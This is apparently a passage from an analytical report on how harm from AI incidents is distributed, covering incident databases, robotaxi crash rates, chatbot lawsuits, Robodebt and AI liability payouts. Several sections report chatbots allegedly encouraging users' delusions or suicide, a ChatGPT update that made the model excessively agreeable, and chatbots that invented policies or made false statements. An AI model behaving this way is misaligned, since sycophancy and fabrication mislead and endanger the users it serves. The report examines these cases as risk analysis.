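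The ten level 5 ratings are hard to believe, so they don't settle the matter. On the survey's thresholds, ten incidents at that level would have cost at least $1 trillion, more than twice the 2016 estimate for Chernobyl and Fukushima combined. Nobody has reported direct losses from AI incidents on that scale. Either the tracker's own thresholds are lower, or the model rated some incidents too high. Rating ten of the 1,498 incidents too high, an error rate below 1%, would be enough to produce the entire top level. Because the total depends mostly on those ten incidents, a few rating errors could change it greatly.

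Even perfect ratings would not show what share of the total harm came from the largest event. The top level has no upper limit, as on the official nuclear scale, so one of the ten incidents at that level could be a thousand times as large as the other nine and still have the same rating.

### Deaths and the Boeing 737 MAX

Deaths can be counted without a severity scale. The database's third entry covers the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners, which killed 346 people, 189 in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. The entry's direct physical rating is 4, which is also the rating on the survey's scale for a disaster that kills a million people.

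The Boeing entry records 346 deaths, while most of the database concerns fraud, fake images and other nonfatal harm. If, for illustration, one in ten of 1,600 entries involved a single death, those entries would add 160 deaths, and the Boeing entry would account for 68% of the total. Counting each crash as a separate event would lower the largest event's share to 37%.

It is doubtful that the Boeing system, known as MCAS, counts as AI. It pushed the nose of the aircraft down after a faulty sensor reading suggested that the nose was too high. It followed fixed rules written by engineers and did not learn from data. Giudici and colleagues describe the tracker as covering "AI, algorithmic, or automated systems", which includes MCAS. Under a narrower definition that requires a system to learn or infer, MCAS would be ordinary automation, and the record would no longer include what may be its deadliest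 entry.

Other entries could replace the Boeing crashes as the largest event. One is a deadly American strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI targeting system reportedly played a part. Another is Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in southern Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people, so if proper warnings would have saved even 1% of them, this entry would involve more deaths than the Boeing crashes. The largest event's share of deaths therefore depends heavily on what an analyst counts as AI and how many deaths they attribute to it.

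Recording quantities would at least make such choices visible. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) proposes having a language model extract lower and upper bounds on the harm in each incident, in a fixed unit such as people injured, so that analysts can total the harm for each period. The paper tests this on injuries from autonomous vehicles and on chatbot incidents, though with only one model and one run.

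### News coverage per incident

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection in *RiskNet*, using keyword filters and language models to search about 683 million news records for AI incidents. They grouped 264,776 reports into 54,386 incidents and found a heavy-tailed pattern with a fitted exponent of about 2.53.

The exponent describes the number of news reports per incident, so it measures press attention. About 30% of incidents had only one report, the average was 4.87, and the maximum was 151. Attention can be far out of proportion to the harm. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer a made-up refund policy. The case became famous around the world, although a tribunal awarded the customer only about C$800.

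Anyone who mistook 2.53 for the tail exponent of harm would conclude that the largest 1% of incidents carry only about 6% of the expected harm, far less than in the nuclear or data-breach records. (Researchers often quote the exponent of the probability density instead, which is one higher than the tail exponent α. If Zhang and colleagues did so, α for news coverage is about 1.53, and the top 1% of incidents would receive about 20% of it.)

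The exponent is unreliable even as a measure of attention. To find other reports of the same incident, the software retrieved the 150 most similar texts in each of two searches. The largest incident has 151 reports, which is one report plus 150 matches, so its size probably reflects the search limit. The rule for grouping reports matters even more. Zhang and colleagues allowed a report to join an incident only if it matched every report already there, and under that rule the largest incident accounts for 0.06% of the reports. When they tried a looser rule that grouped reports linked by a chain of matches, more than 260,000 reports, nearly the whole set, merged into one incident.

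RiskNet labels each incident with a risk level, but the levels are the legal categories of the EU's AI Act and do not measure how much harm occurred. The model that assigned them matched the expert-reviewed labels in only 54% of test cases.

### Incidents and usage

None of these counts adjusts for how much people use AI, so none can show whether AI is becoming safer to use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, tries to account for usage with two indices, both set to 1 in 2023. The incident index averages generative AI entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's misuse disclosures, and Anthropic's misuse disclosures. The usage index combines the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on AI models, with double weight on spending.

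By 2025 the incident index stood at 3.8 and the usage index at 19.3. Incidents had grown by roughly 100% a year and usage by roughly 350%, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80%. When the authors recalculated this ratio leaving out one series at a time, its 2025 value was still only 11% to 31% of its 2023 level. They also left out pairs of series, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 single and paired variants. It rose sharply in the variant that left out both the database and the lawsuits, which the authors attribute partly to missing data for 2023.

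These checks show that the fall does not come from any one series, but they cannot rule out a bias shared by several. Underreporting is an obvious candidate. Entries in the database roughly doubled while business spending on AI models grew 25-fold. A small group of editors could not have processed 25 times as many incidents, and they would not have wanted a separate entry for each repeat of a known failure. If the share of incidents that the sources recorded fell by 80% between 2023 and 2025, the index would also fall by 80%, even if the true rate of incidents per unit of usage stayed constant.

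Trout and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They suspect that growing underreporting in the database heavily outweighs the effect of greater public attention to AI. They also note a bias in the other direction, since companies that invest in detection find more misuse and their disclosures include harm they prevented. The only comparison within a single company is less encouraging than the main result. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%.

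There is good evidence that usage has grown faster than recorded incidents. A real fall in the rate of harm is plausible but much less certain, and Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy for strong conclusions. They add that the ratio of incidents to usage can't show how losses are distributed. If most expected harm comes from rare events, even a real 80% fall in everyday incidents would remove only a small part of the total.

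### Are the worst incidents getting worse?

Despite this good news, Trout and colleagues warn of "thickening tails". Their first example is the Air Canada refund. By 2025, a Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, was suing Google over false statements in AI search results that had allegedly cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Trout and colleagues expect that some of the wrongful-death suits now before the courts could each settle for millions or tens of millions. They also cite Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. They argue that losses from AI agents could become heavy-tailed without more effort to control the largest risks.

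The warning may well be right, but a few named cases are weak evidence for it. The lawsuit figures are allegations or guesses about settlements. The concern about the Mythos models is what someone might do with them, so they are evidence about expected harm and add little to the record of realised harm. Whether severity appears to be growing also depends on the starting point. The Boeing crashes are in the same database and came years before the Air Canada case, so if automation of every kind counts, the worst recorded incident has not grown steadily. For generative AI alone, the record begins in about 2022 with very few users, so almost any later case would look like growth.

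The largest loss also tends to grow as incidents accumulate, even if the tail of the loss distribution stays the same. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, a year with 3.8 times as many incidents will typically have a largest loss about 2.4 times as big. Detecting a thicker tail would take dozens of large losses with known amounts from each period.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *High Severity Multiple Categories*, the number of reported incidents rated moderate or high in several categories has risen every year since 2012 and almost doubled between 2023 and 2024. But the total number of reported incidents has also been rising, so severe ones would have become more numerous even if their share had stayed the same. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reports, according to the Initiative, and fraud's share has grown every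 year since 2021.

A change in press coverage could produce both the falling incident rate and the growing severity, even if AI systems remained exactly as dangerous as before. Suppose that the true rate of losses per unit of usage stays constant, that losses follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, and that journalists cover only losses above a threshold, which triples as AI failures become routine. Recorded incidents per unit of usage then fall by a factor of 3^1.5, or about 5.2. That leaves them at 19% of their former level, close to the 20% in the index, while the average recorded loss triples.

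The close match with the index is partly luck, because two of the index's four series are company disclosures that do not depend on journalists. Secrecy could also distort the record in the opposite direction, because businesses have reasons to hide their AI failures, including expensive ones. The largest losses in the databases may therefore not be the largest that have occurred.

If news outlets covered only increasingly severe incidents, the tail exponent α would not change, because a Pareto tail has the same exponent above any threshold. Estimating α for each period would therefore be a fairer test of whether the tail is thickening than listing the worst cases. This would require data on losses in dollars or deaths, from a source that records incidents whether or not they make the news, as American crash reporting does for automated vehicles.

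## Driverless cars and chatbots: harm to a few people at a time

American companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes, including many that no journalist would cover. California has required this since 2014, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, since 2021. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars travel without a human driver. Chatbot companies publish nothing comparable. With both cars and chatbots, though, a single failure usually harms one person or a few, so total harm should grow roughly in proportion to use.

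### News reports against collision reports

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well news coverage tracks crashes. They compared 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between July 2014 and February 2025, with California's mandatory collision reports from 2019 on. The monthly counts had a correlation of 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for a delay in news coverage raised the correlation to 0.199 at most, which was still not statistically significant.

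They also used each record separately to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion", according to the level and trend of incidents. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement was unavoidable because the database had no incidents in 54% of the months, which put them in a phase that California's record never entered. The 75 incidents also include events outside California and Teslas under human supervision. Even so, trends in news coverage can be misleading. When the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, the database's series rose slightly because press coverage surged, while Cruise's collisions in California fell to nearly zero.

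The database rates 33 of the 75 incidents as negligible, 39 as minor and three as substantial, so 96% are negligible or minor. These ratings are not good evidence for many small harms, because they measure impact on national security rather than injury, and Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is a poor guide to physical harm. The three substantial incidents are a Cruise crash, allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver assistance, and a problem with the Waze navigation app during a wildfire. The deaths of a Tesla driver in 2016 and a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in 2018 are not among them.

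### Crashes per mile

Rates per mile are much more informative. By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The table's last two columns give the approximate number of crashes these rates imply.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Human crashes over the same distance |
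|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 182 | 1,023 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 |

Waymo raised its estimate of the human injury-crash rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to the police. Without that adjustment, its cars would appear to have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, instead of 82%.

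An independent study reached a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) examined the federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 in *Rise of the machines*, written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body. Of the 1,692 records, 42% were duplicates or updates, partly because both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, reported every Cruise crash. The researchers removed these, along with incidents on private property, incidents with the automation off, and events that were not really crashes, which left 736. After reading each description, they judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of these incidents. No crash in the federal data had killed anyone.

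IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The reduction in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The study still depends on Waymo's own mileage data and on crash reports that companies write themselves, but the close agreement on injuries makes a large error in method less likely.

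Many of these crashes also had little to do with AI failure. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an NHTSA analysis, covers 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. The automated vehicle was standing still in about 60% of the crashes that happened with the automation engaged. In 97% of rear-end collisions, the other driver ran into the automated vehicle. A count of all crashes involving driverless cars therefore overstates the harm their software causes.

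Without mileage, the federal crash counts can mislead badly. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to disclose how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ are not crashing because they are not running* put the totals in mid-2026 at 18 crashes for Tesla and roughly 697 for Waymo. But Waymo had about 3,000 robotaxis, while Tesla had 31 in active use, only 14 of them without a human monitor. Tesla had therefore reported about 2.5 times as many crashes per vehicle, even though its total was far lower. This comparison is crude, since both fleets had changed size and the cars may drive very different distances.

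### How much harm one crash can do

A crash can hurt only the people in and around the vehicles. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis* describes a collision in Phoenix in November 2026, when a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into a second one. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. That is probably near the upper end of the range of harm from a multi-vehicle collision in city traffic.

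No one can calculate the largest-event share exactly, because the federal reports give the worst injury in each crash but not the number of people hurt. We can still set a rough limit. If the worst of Waymo's 182 injury crashes hurt ten people and the others hurt one each, the worst crash would account for 5% of everyone injured. The share is much higher for serious injuries, because there were only three such crashes and the worst must account for at least a third of the total. That higher share reflects the small number of crashes and is not evidence of a heavy tail.

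Human drivers have far more crashes than Waymo, and even the worst one adds little to total deaths. In 2018 a limousine crash in Schoharie, New York, killed 20 people in the deadliest American transport accident in nine years. Those deaths were about 0.05% of the roughly 37,000 on American roads that year. If Waymo drove ten times as far at its present crash rate, it would have about 1,800 injury crashes, but the number of people one crash can hurt would stay the same, so the worst crash would make up a smaller share of the total.

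### The Cruise crash, in injuries and in dollars

The Cruise crash of October 2023 looks very different depending on how harm is measured. In San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. One person was badly hurt, partly by the first car. In a record of bodily harm, the crash is one serious injury among several.

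After the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise took all its driverless cars off the road. According to press reports, it settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million. It also agreed to a federal penalty of $1.5 million for incomplete crash reports. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. Teoh and colleagues write that this crash and the fatal Uber one were enough to shut down automated driving programmes.

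The crash accounts for only part of that $10 billion. Most of it was development spending that General Motors had already made, and when the company withdrew, it cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. Cruise had also made matters worse by failing to tell regulators clearly that its car had dragged the pedestrian. Whether one event dominates depends on how much of the loss is attributed to the crash, which is a matter of judgment.

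Suppose the other 1,492 crashes in NHTSA's analysis cost an average of $50,000 each, or about $75 million in all. If the Cruise crash's only cost were a $10 million settlement, it would make up 12% of the total. If an analyst also blamed it for $1 billion of General Motors' losses, its share would be 93%. Safety upgrades posed the same difficulty in the nuclear record. The injury count is the better measure of harm to the public, since most of the larger sum fell on a company and its shareholders. An investor or an insurer of the company's earnings would reasonably use the larger sum instead.

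### Chatbots and users in crisis

Chatbot use has no obvious unit of measurement comparable to miles driven. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, note that failure in many AI systems is hard to define in terms of time, so researchers often assess generative systems by the share of tasks they get wrong. They add that companies' reliability data are often proprietary. An error rate is also a poor measure of harm, because most wrong answers hurt nobody and a conversation that deepens someone's despair may continue for weeks without a factual mistake.

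The best public figures on scale come from OpenAI, which estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was around 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the estimate considerably. More importantly, the figure counts people in distress, whether ChatGPT helped them, made them worse, or had no effect.

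Lawsuits describe harm directly, but they are few. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". It also faces more than a dozen private suits. Each state suit covers many users, so a settlement would appear in a financial record as one large loss.

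One of the private suits shows why causation is hard to establish. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from turning to his family. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Both accounts of the conversations could be accurate. The court would have to decide what would have happened if he had never used ChatGPT, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to determine that.

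Adding up the harm across all users requires knowing how many would have died anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, roughly 74,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Users differ from the world population in age and country, so the true baseline could be well above or below this.

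A 1% change in that number, up or down, would mean about 740 deaths a year, more than twice the toll of the two Boeing crashes. Nobody would notice it in ordinary mortality statistics. Comparing users with non-users would not solve this, because people already in crisis may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Users would then die at a higher rate than non-users even if the conversations helped. A dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with chatbots causing hundreds of deaths a year, causing almost none, or saving more lives than they take.

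Probably no single conversation accounts for much of the total harm from chatbots, whatever that total is. The harm from one conversation is less limited than the harm from one driverless car crash, since a user might go on to hurt other people, and the attorneys general allege that ChatGPT assisted violence. But most of the alleged harm is to the user.

### When the software fails everywhere

These limits apply to a single crash or harmful conversation, not to how many of them can have the same cause.

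Waymo's recalls show how widely its cars share faults. In June 2026 it recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways. All of them had the fault, according to *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had by then banned Waymo from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

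A software fix can reach every car too, but it may not work. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a federal inquiry into cars that passed stopped school buses. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating all the affected vehicles.

So far these faults have led to separate incidents over many months, because a car has to meet a school bus or a closed lane before the fault matters. Such faults raise the rate of incidents, but the total harm is still a sum of small losses. A bad update that affected every car at once could instead cause many crashes before Waymo stopped the cars. If it gave each of the 4,488 cars a 1% chance of an injury crash in that time, it would cause about 45 such crashes, a quarter of the number in the company's whole driverless record to June 2026. A 10%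 chance would result in about 450, more than twice the number in that record.

No such failure has happened, so it adds nothing to realised harm. How much it adds to expected harm depends on its probability, which nobody can estimate from crash records. For example, a 5% chance of the larger failure in a given year would add about 22 injury crashes to that year's expected total. Waymo can reduce both the probability and the size of such a failure by releasing each update to a few cars first.

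OpenAI has already had a failure that reached many users at once. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and began to withdraw it three days later. It later acknowledged that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. There is no reliable estimate of the harm, if any. But if an update raised the suicide rate among 800 million users by 10% for three days, about 60 more people would die. This would be one event as deadly as the crash of a small airliner if harm is counted by underlying fault, or 60 separate deaths if it is counted by victim. Nobody could tell those deaths apart from the 600 or so suicides expected among the same users in those three days.

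## Robodebt and the Anthropic copyright settlement: many small claims from one cause

Two real cases raise the same counting problem as the hypothetical sixty deaths from a bad ChatGPT update, but with known sums of money. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's automated Robodebt scheme used an unlawful calculation to claim debts from hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims over pirated books. In both cases the typical claim was a few thousand dollars, and all the claims resulted from one decision.

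### How income averaging created debts

APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the Australian financial regulator's summary of the official inquiry, explains that the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records mostly gave annual totals. The scheme relied heavily on "income averaging", which spread the annual total evenly over the year. If the average was higher than the income a person had reported while on benefits, the system calculated an overpayment.

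Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight from July to December, then stops work and receives a benefit from January to June. The Australian tax year starts in July, so the student's annual income is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight. In this example, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight. The student earned nothing while on the benefit, so they owe nothing. But averaging assigns A$500 of income to each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, which cuts each payment by A$150 and produces a debt of A$1,950.

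Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the method for the inquiry, wrote in The Conversation that averaging income in effect assumes stable earnings all year. Earnings are unlikely to be stable for people who don't work standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. The head of the inquiry called the use of averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

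*Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier Senate inquiry, estimates that Robodebt raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, or roughly A$2,000 each. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered about that much. The typical debt may have been smaller than these averages.

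Even the number of victims varies by source. The Australian Prime Minister's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims. When the government announced refunds in 2020, it counted 470,000 debts, but one person could have several.

Like the Boeing system, Robodebt was simple automation and not AI in the narrow sense, but the AI Incident Database includes it as a single incident.

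Much of the harm was not financial. The royal commission's report, quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), found that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money". Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes recipients who could not answer the letters because of disability or distress. Markers on some files should have kept vulnerable people out of the scheme or got them more help, but officials applied them inconsistently, and many lapsed. Two mothers told the commission about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debt demands.

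The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019. In 2020, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based on averaging. That settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, about A$1,100 for each of the 433,000 people. Total compensation therefore came to more than three-quarters of the sum originally recovered, in addition to the refunds.

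### What changes with the counting unit

Robodebt produced A$1.73 billion in claimed debts. If each person's debt counts as a separate event, the losses are many and small. Even a debt of A$100,000, far above the average, would be only 0.006% of the total. But all the debts came from one faulty rule, and if that rule counts as the event, a single event accounts for the whole total.

Both counts are arithmetically correct, but only the second is compatible with the single-big-jump principle's assumption of independence. If an analyst treated the 433,000 debts as independent, with a standard deviation equal to their average of A$4,000, the standard deviation of the total would be A$4,000 times the square root of 433,000, or about A$2.6 million. That is 0.15% of the total, so the analyst would conclude that the total was almost perfectly predictable. In fact, all the debts depended on the same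 legal question, and when the government conceded it, the entire A$1.73 billion in debts disappeared.

A record with one row per victim can therefore make a dangerous process look safe. The many rows look like a large sample, but Robodebt provides only one observation for estimating how often a rule like this goes wrong.

### The Anthropic settlement

The case against Anthropic began in 2024 as a suit by three authors. News From The States reports that in June 2025, federal judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, but that Anthropic had infringed the authors' rights by copying and storing more than 7 million pirated works. The company settled before a trial planned for December, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026.

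The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) counts 482,460 works, which makes the payment about $3,100 per work before fees and costs, or about four times the usual legal minimum of $750. By April 2026, rightsholders had filed claims for 91.3% of the works.

An analyst could count the Anthropic dispute as 7 million pirated copies, 482,460 works covered by the settlement, nearly 595,000 possible rightsholders whom the settlement's administrator tried to contact, or one lawsuit. There are far fewer works than copies partly because the settlement covered only books with a standard identification number and a timely copyright registration. Paying $3,100 for each of the 7 million copies would have cost almost $22 billion, although many of them would not have qualified under any settlement.

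The claims were also linked because, had the case gone to trial, one verdict would have decided nearly all of them. Few rightsholders left the group to pursue their own claims, and those who did so in time held only 1,802 works. The notice to rightsholders gave a range of possible damages from $200 to $150,000 per work, or $96 million to $72 billion for the whole list. If Anthropic had won, rightsholders would have received nothing. Anthropic therefore could not have used the average claim of about $3,000 to work out how much money to set aside.

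### The distribution of AI payouts

Reuters' *Growing AI liability risks outpace policyholders' ability to address them* (2025) gives a median of $4 million for settled AI lawsuits, based on data from the insurance technology firm Testudo. That figure predates the Anthropic settlement, which was 375 times as large.

A median is nearly useless for finding out whether one event dominates. Suppose 100 settlements have an average and a median of $4 million. Adding a $1.5 billion settlement leaves the median almost unchanged but raises the average to about $19 million, and the new settlement makes up 79% of the total. The gap between average and median is smaller in American securities class actions, which have a much longer history. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Securities Class Action Trends* reports an average of $56.4 million and a median of $20 million for 39 settlements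 in the first half of 2026.

If AI settlements above the median followed a Pareto curve with α = 1.5, about one in 14,500 settlements would be at least 375 times the median. At α = 1 it would be one in 750, and at α = 0.5 one in 39. There have been far fewer than 14,500 AI settlements, so the Anthropic case suggests a very heavy tail. But it is weak evidence for any particular α, because it is a single case that attracts attention for its size.

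No complete public list of AI payouts exists. The table gives nine well-known ones. The amounts for the four privacy cases come from AI Standard of Care, a website about AI liability. The amount of the Tesla award comes from Econofact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026), and the amount of the DoNotPay penalty comes from Seampoint's *The AI Liability Squeeze*.

| Year | Company | Subject | Amount |
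|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Facebook | Face recognition in users' photos | $650 million |
| 2021 | TikTok | Users' biometric data | $92 million |
| 2022 | Google | Face recognition in users' photos | $100 million |
| 2024 | Air Canada | Refund policy invented by a chatbot | about C$800 |
| 2024 | Cruise | Pedestrian dragged by a robotaxi | $8–12 million |
| 2025 | DoNotPay | Untested "robot lawyer" | $193,000 |
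| 2025 | Clearview AI | Photos of faces collected from the web | $51.75 million |
| 2025 | Tesla | Fatal crash involving Autopilot | over $240 million |
| 2025 | Anthropic | Pirated books | $1.5 billion |

Some of these amounts are uncertain. Clearview gave its claimants a 23% stake in the company, so the figure is a valuation of that stake. A jury set the Tesla award, and an appeal could change it.

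The concentration of payouts does not depend on one case. If we count Cruise's payout as $10 million, the nine payouts total about $2.64 billion, and Anthropic's share is 57%. Without Anthropic, the total is $1.14 billion, and Facebook's share is also 57%. Without Facebook as well, Tesla's share of the remainder is 49%.

However, famous cases tend to be large, and the median in the table is $92 million, 23 times the median Testudo found. Adding about 90 settlements of $4 million each would reduce Anthropic's share to half, and adding about 3,100 would reduce it to 10%. Adding Robodebt's refunds and compensation instead, roughly US$900 million, would reduce it to 42%.

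Counting the same money by victim reverses the result. The largest individual losses are then in the Tesla case, where one person died and another was injured. If they shared the award equally, each would receive about $120 million, or 5% of the table's total. The Anthropic settlement divides into hundreds of thousands of payments of about $3,000, and Facebook's into about 1.6 million payments averaging around $400 before fees.

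Five of the nine payouts (Anthropic, Facebook, Google, TikTok and Clearview) settled class actions, and those five account for about 91% of the money. Most of the big events in this record therefore combine many small claims. Where a law sets damages per work or per person, the payout depends mainly on how many works or people one practice affected, which can be millions for a large technology company.

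### Is a payout a measure of harm?

There are good reasons to doubt that payouts track harm. Cruise paid around $10 million to a woman with severe injuries, while the jury awarded about 24 times as much for the Tesla crash. Someone died in the Tesla crash, but the greater harm does not explain the whole gap. The Anthropic settlement assigns the same amount to every work on the list, whether its author lost many sales to piracy or none.

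Other losses never lead to a payout. Tom's Hardware reports that criminals used a fake video of an executive to steal £20 million from the engineering firm Arup. This loss would not appear in a table of settlements because no AI company paid for it.

The mismatch between AI harms and lawsuits goes well beyond a few examples. *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September 2026 report by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research institute RAND. Of the 249 lawsuits over generative AI that they examined, 150 (60%) concerned intellectual property or improper training. Of 713 public incidents involving generative AI, 599 (84%) concerned misinformation and deepfakes. *Visible to the Court* (2026), a study of American federal court opinions, also finds a disconnect between documented AI harms and litigated ones. People who lose money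 to a deepfake often can't identify the criminal, let alone sue, whereas the writers in the Anthropic case knew whom to sue and could claim damages set by law for each work.

The record of payouts is also incomplete. The insurer Allianz says that many AI losses are classified under other headings, such as cyber or product liability (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*). Most of the suits are also recent. *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that generative AI lawsuits in the United States grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. Many of them, including the suits over chatbot harm, have not yet led to a payment.

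So the 57% measures what some defendants paid or may have to pay. It helps a company decide how much to hold in reserve, but it is very weak evidence of how harm is distributed among the public.

### Did deployment cause this loss?

Another reason the Anthropic settlement is a poor example of harm from deployed AI is that the dispute was about how the company acquired books. Anthropic would have faced the same claim if it had downloaded the books and never released a chatbot. Alsup had ruled that the training was lawful, and Anthropic stated in the settlement that none of its commercially released language models was trained on the two pirate collections at issue. The authors also kept their right to sue over anything the models produce. Some news reports obscure the distinction between acquisition and training. Fortune (2026), for example, describes a settlement for using pirated copies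 to train Claude.

The settlement should not count as harm that deployed systems do to people. An investor might reasonably count it as a cost of AI in a broader sense, on the grounds that companies collect such data only because they intend to sell a product.

The payouts are still uneven without the Anthropic settlement. Clearview's case was also partly about collecting data, and if both are excluded, Facebook accounts for 60% of the total. An even stricter list of only the Tesla, Cruise, DoNotPay and Air Canada cases totals about $250 million, 96% of it from Tesla. But four cases are too few to support any conclusion about the tail, and the jury in the Tesla case also held the human driver responsible for the crash.

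### Choosing the unit

Compensation should be assessed for each victim individually. A debt of A$2,000 is a tiny fraction of a A$1.73 billion total, but it can be several weeks' income for someone on benefits. An average per person is not much better than the total, because two people with the same debt may have suffered very differently.

Losses should be grouped by cause when planning prevention or reserves. A practical test for whether losses belong in the same group is whether they would have happened, or not happened, together. The Robodebt claims did because they shared a rule, and the Anthropic claims did because they shared a legal defence. A company facing such claims needs enough money for all of them at once, or time to find it. Silicon Canals reports that Anthropic was given time to pay in four instalments, starting with $300 million in October 2025 and ending with a payment due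 in September 2027.

How broadly to define the cause depends on who holds the reserve. For Anthropic, the cause was its own decision to download the books. But Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI and Microsoft also face copyright suits, and one ruling could affect several developers. An insurer that covers them all should treat the ruling as the common cause. Because people can reasonably disagree about where to draw this line, Trout and colleagues suggest that insurance contracts specify what makes claims count as linked.

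Robodebt also shows the risk of dealing with a common cause one victim at a time. Tribunals repeatedly rejected income averaging in individual appeals, but the government kept using it for everyone else. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended that the benefits agency set up a system to identify tribunal cases that raise wider legal issues and refer them to senior officials. It also recommended a body with the power to audit automated decisions. With either in place, an early successful appeal could have led the government to stop using income averaging, instead of just cancelling one person's debt.

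## Failures at a shared AI supplier

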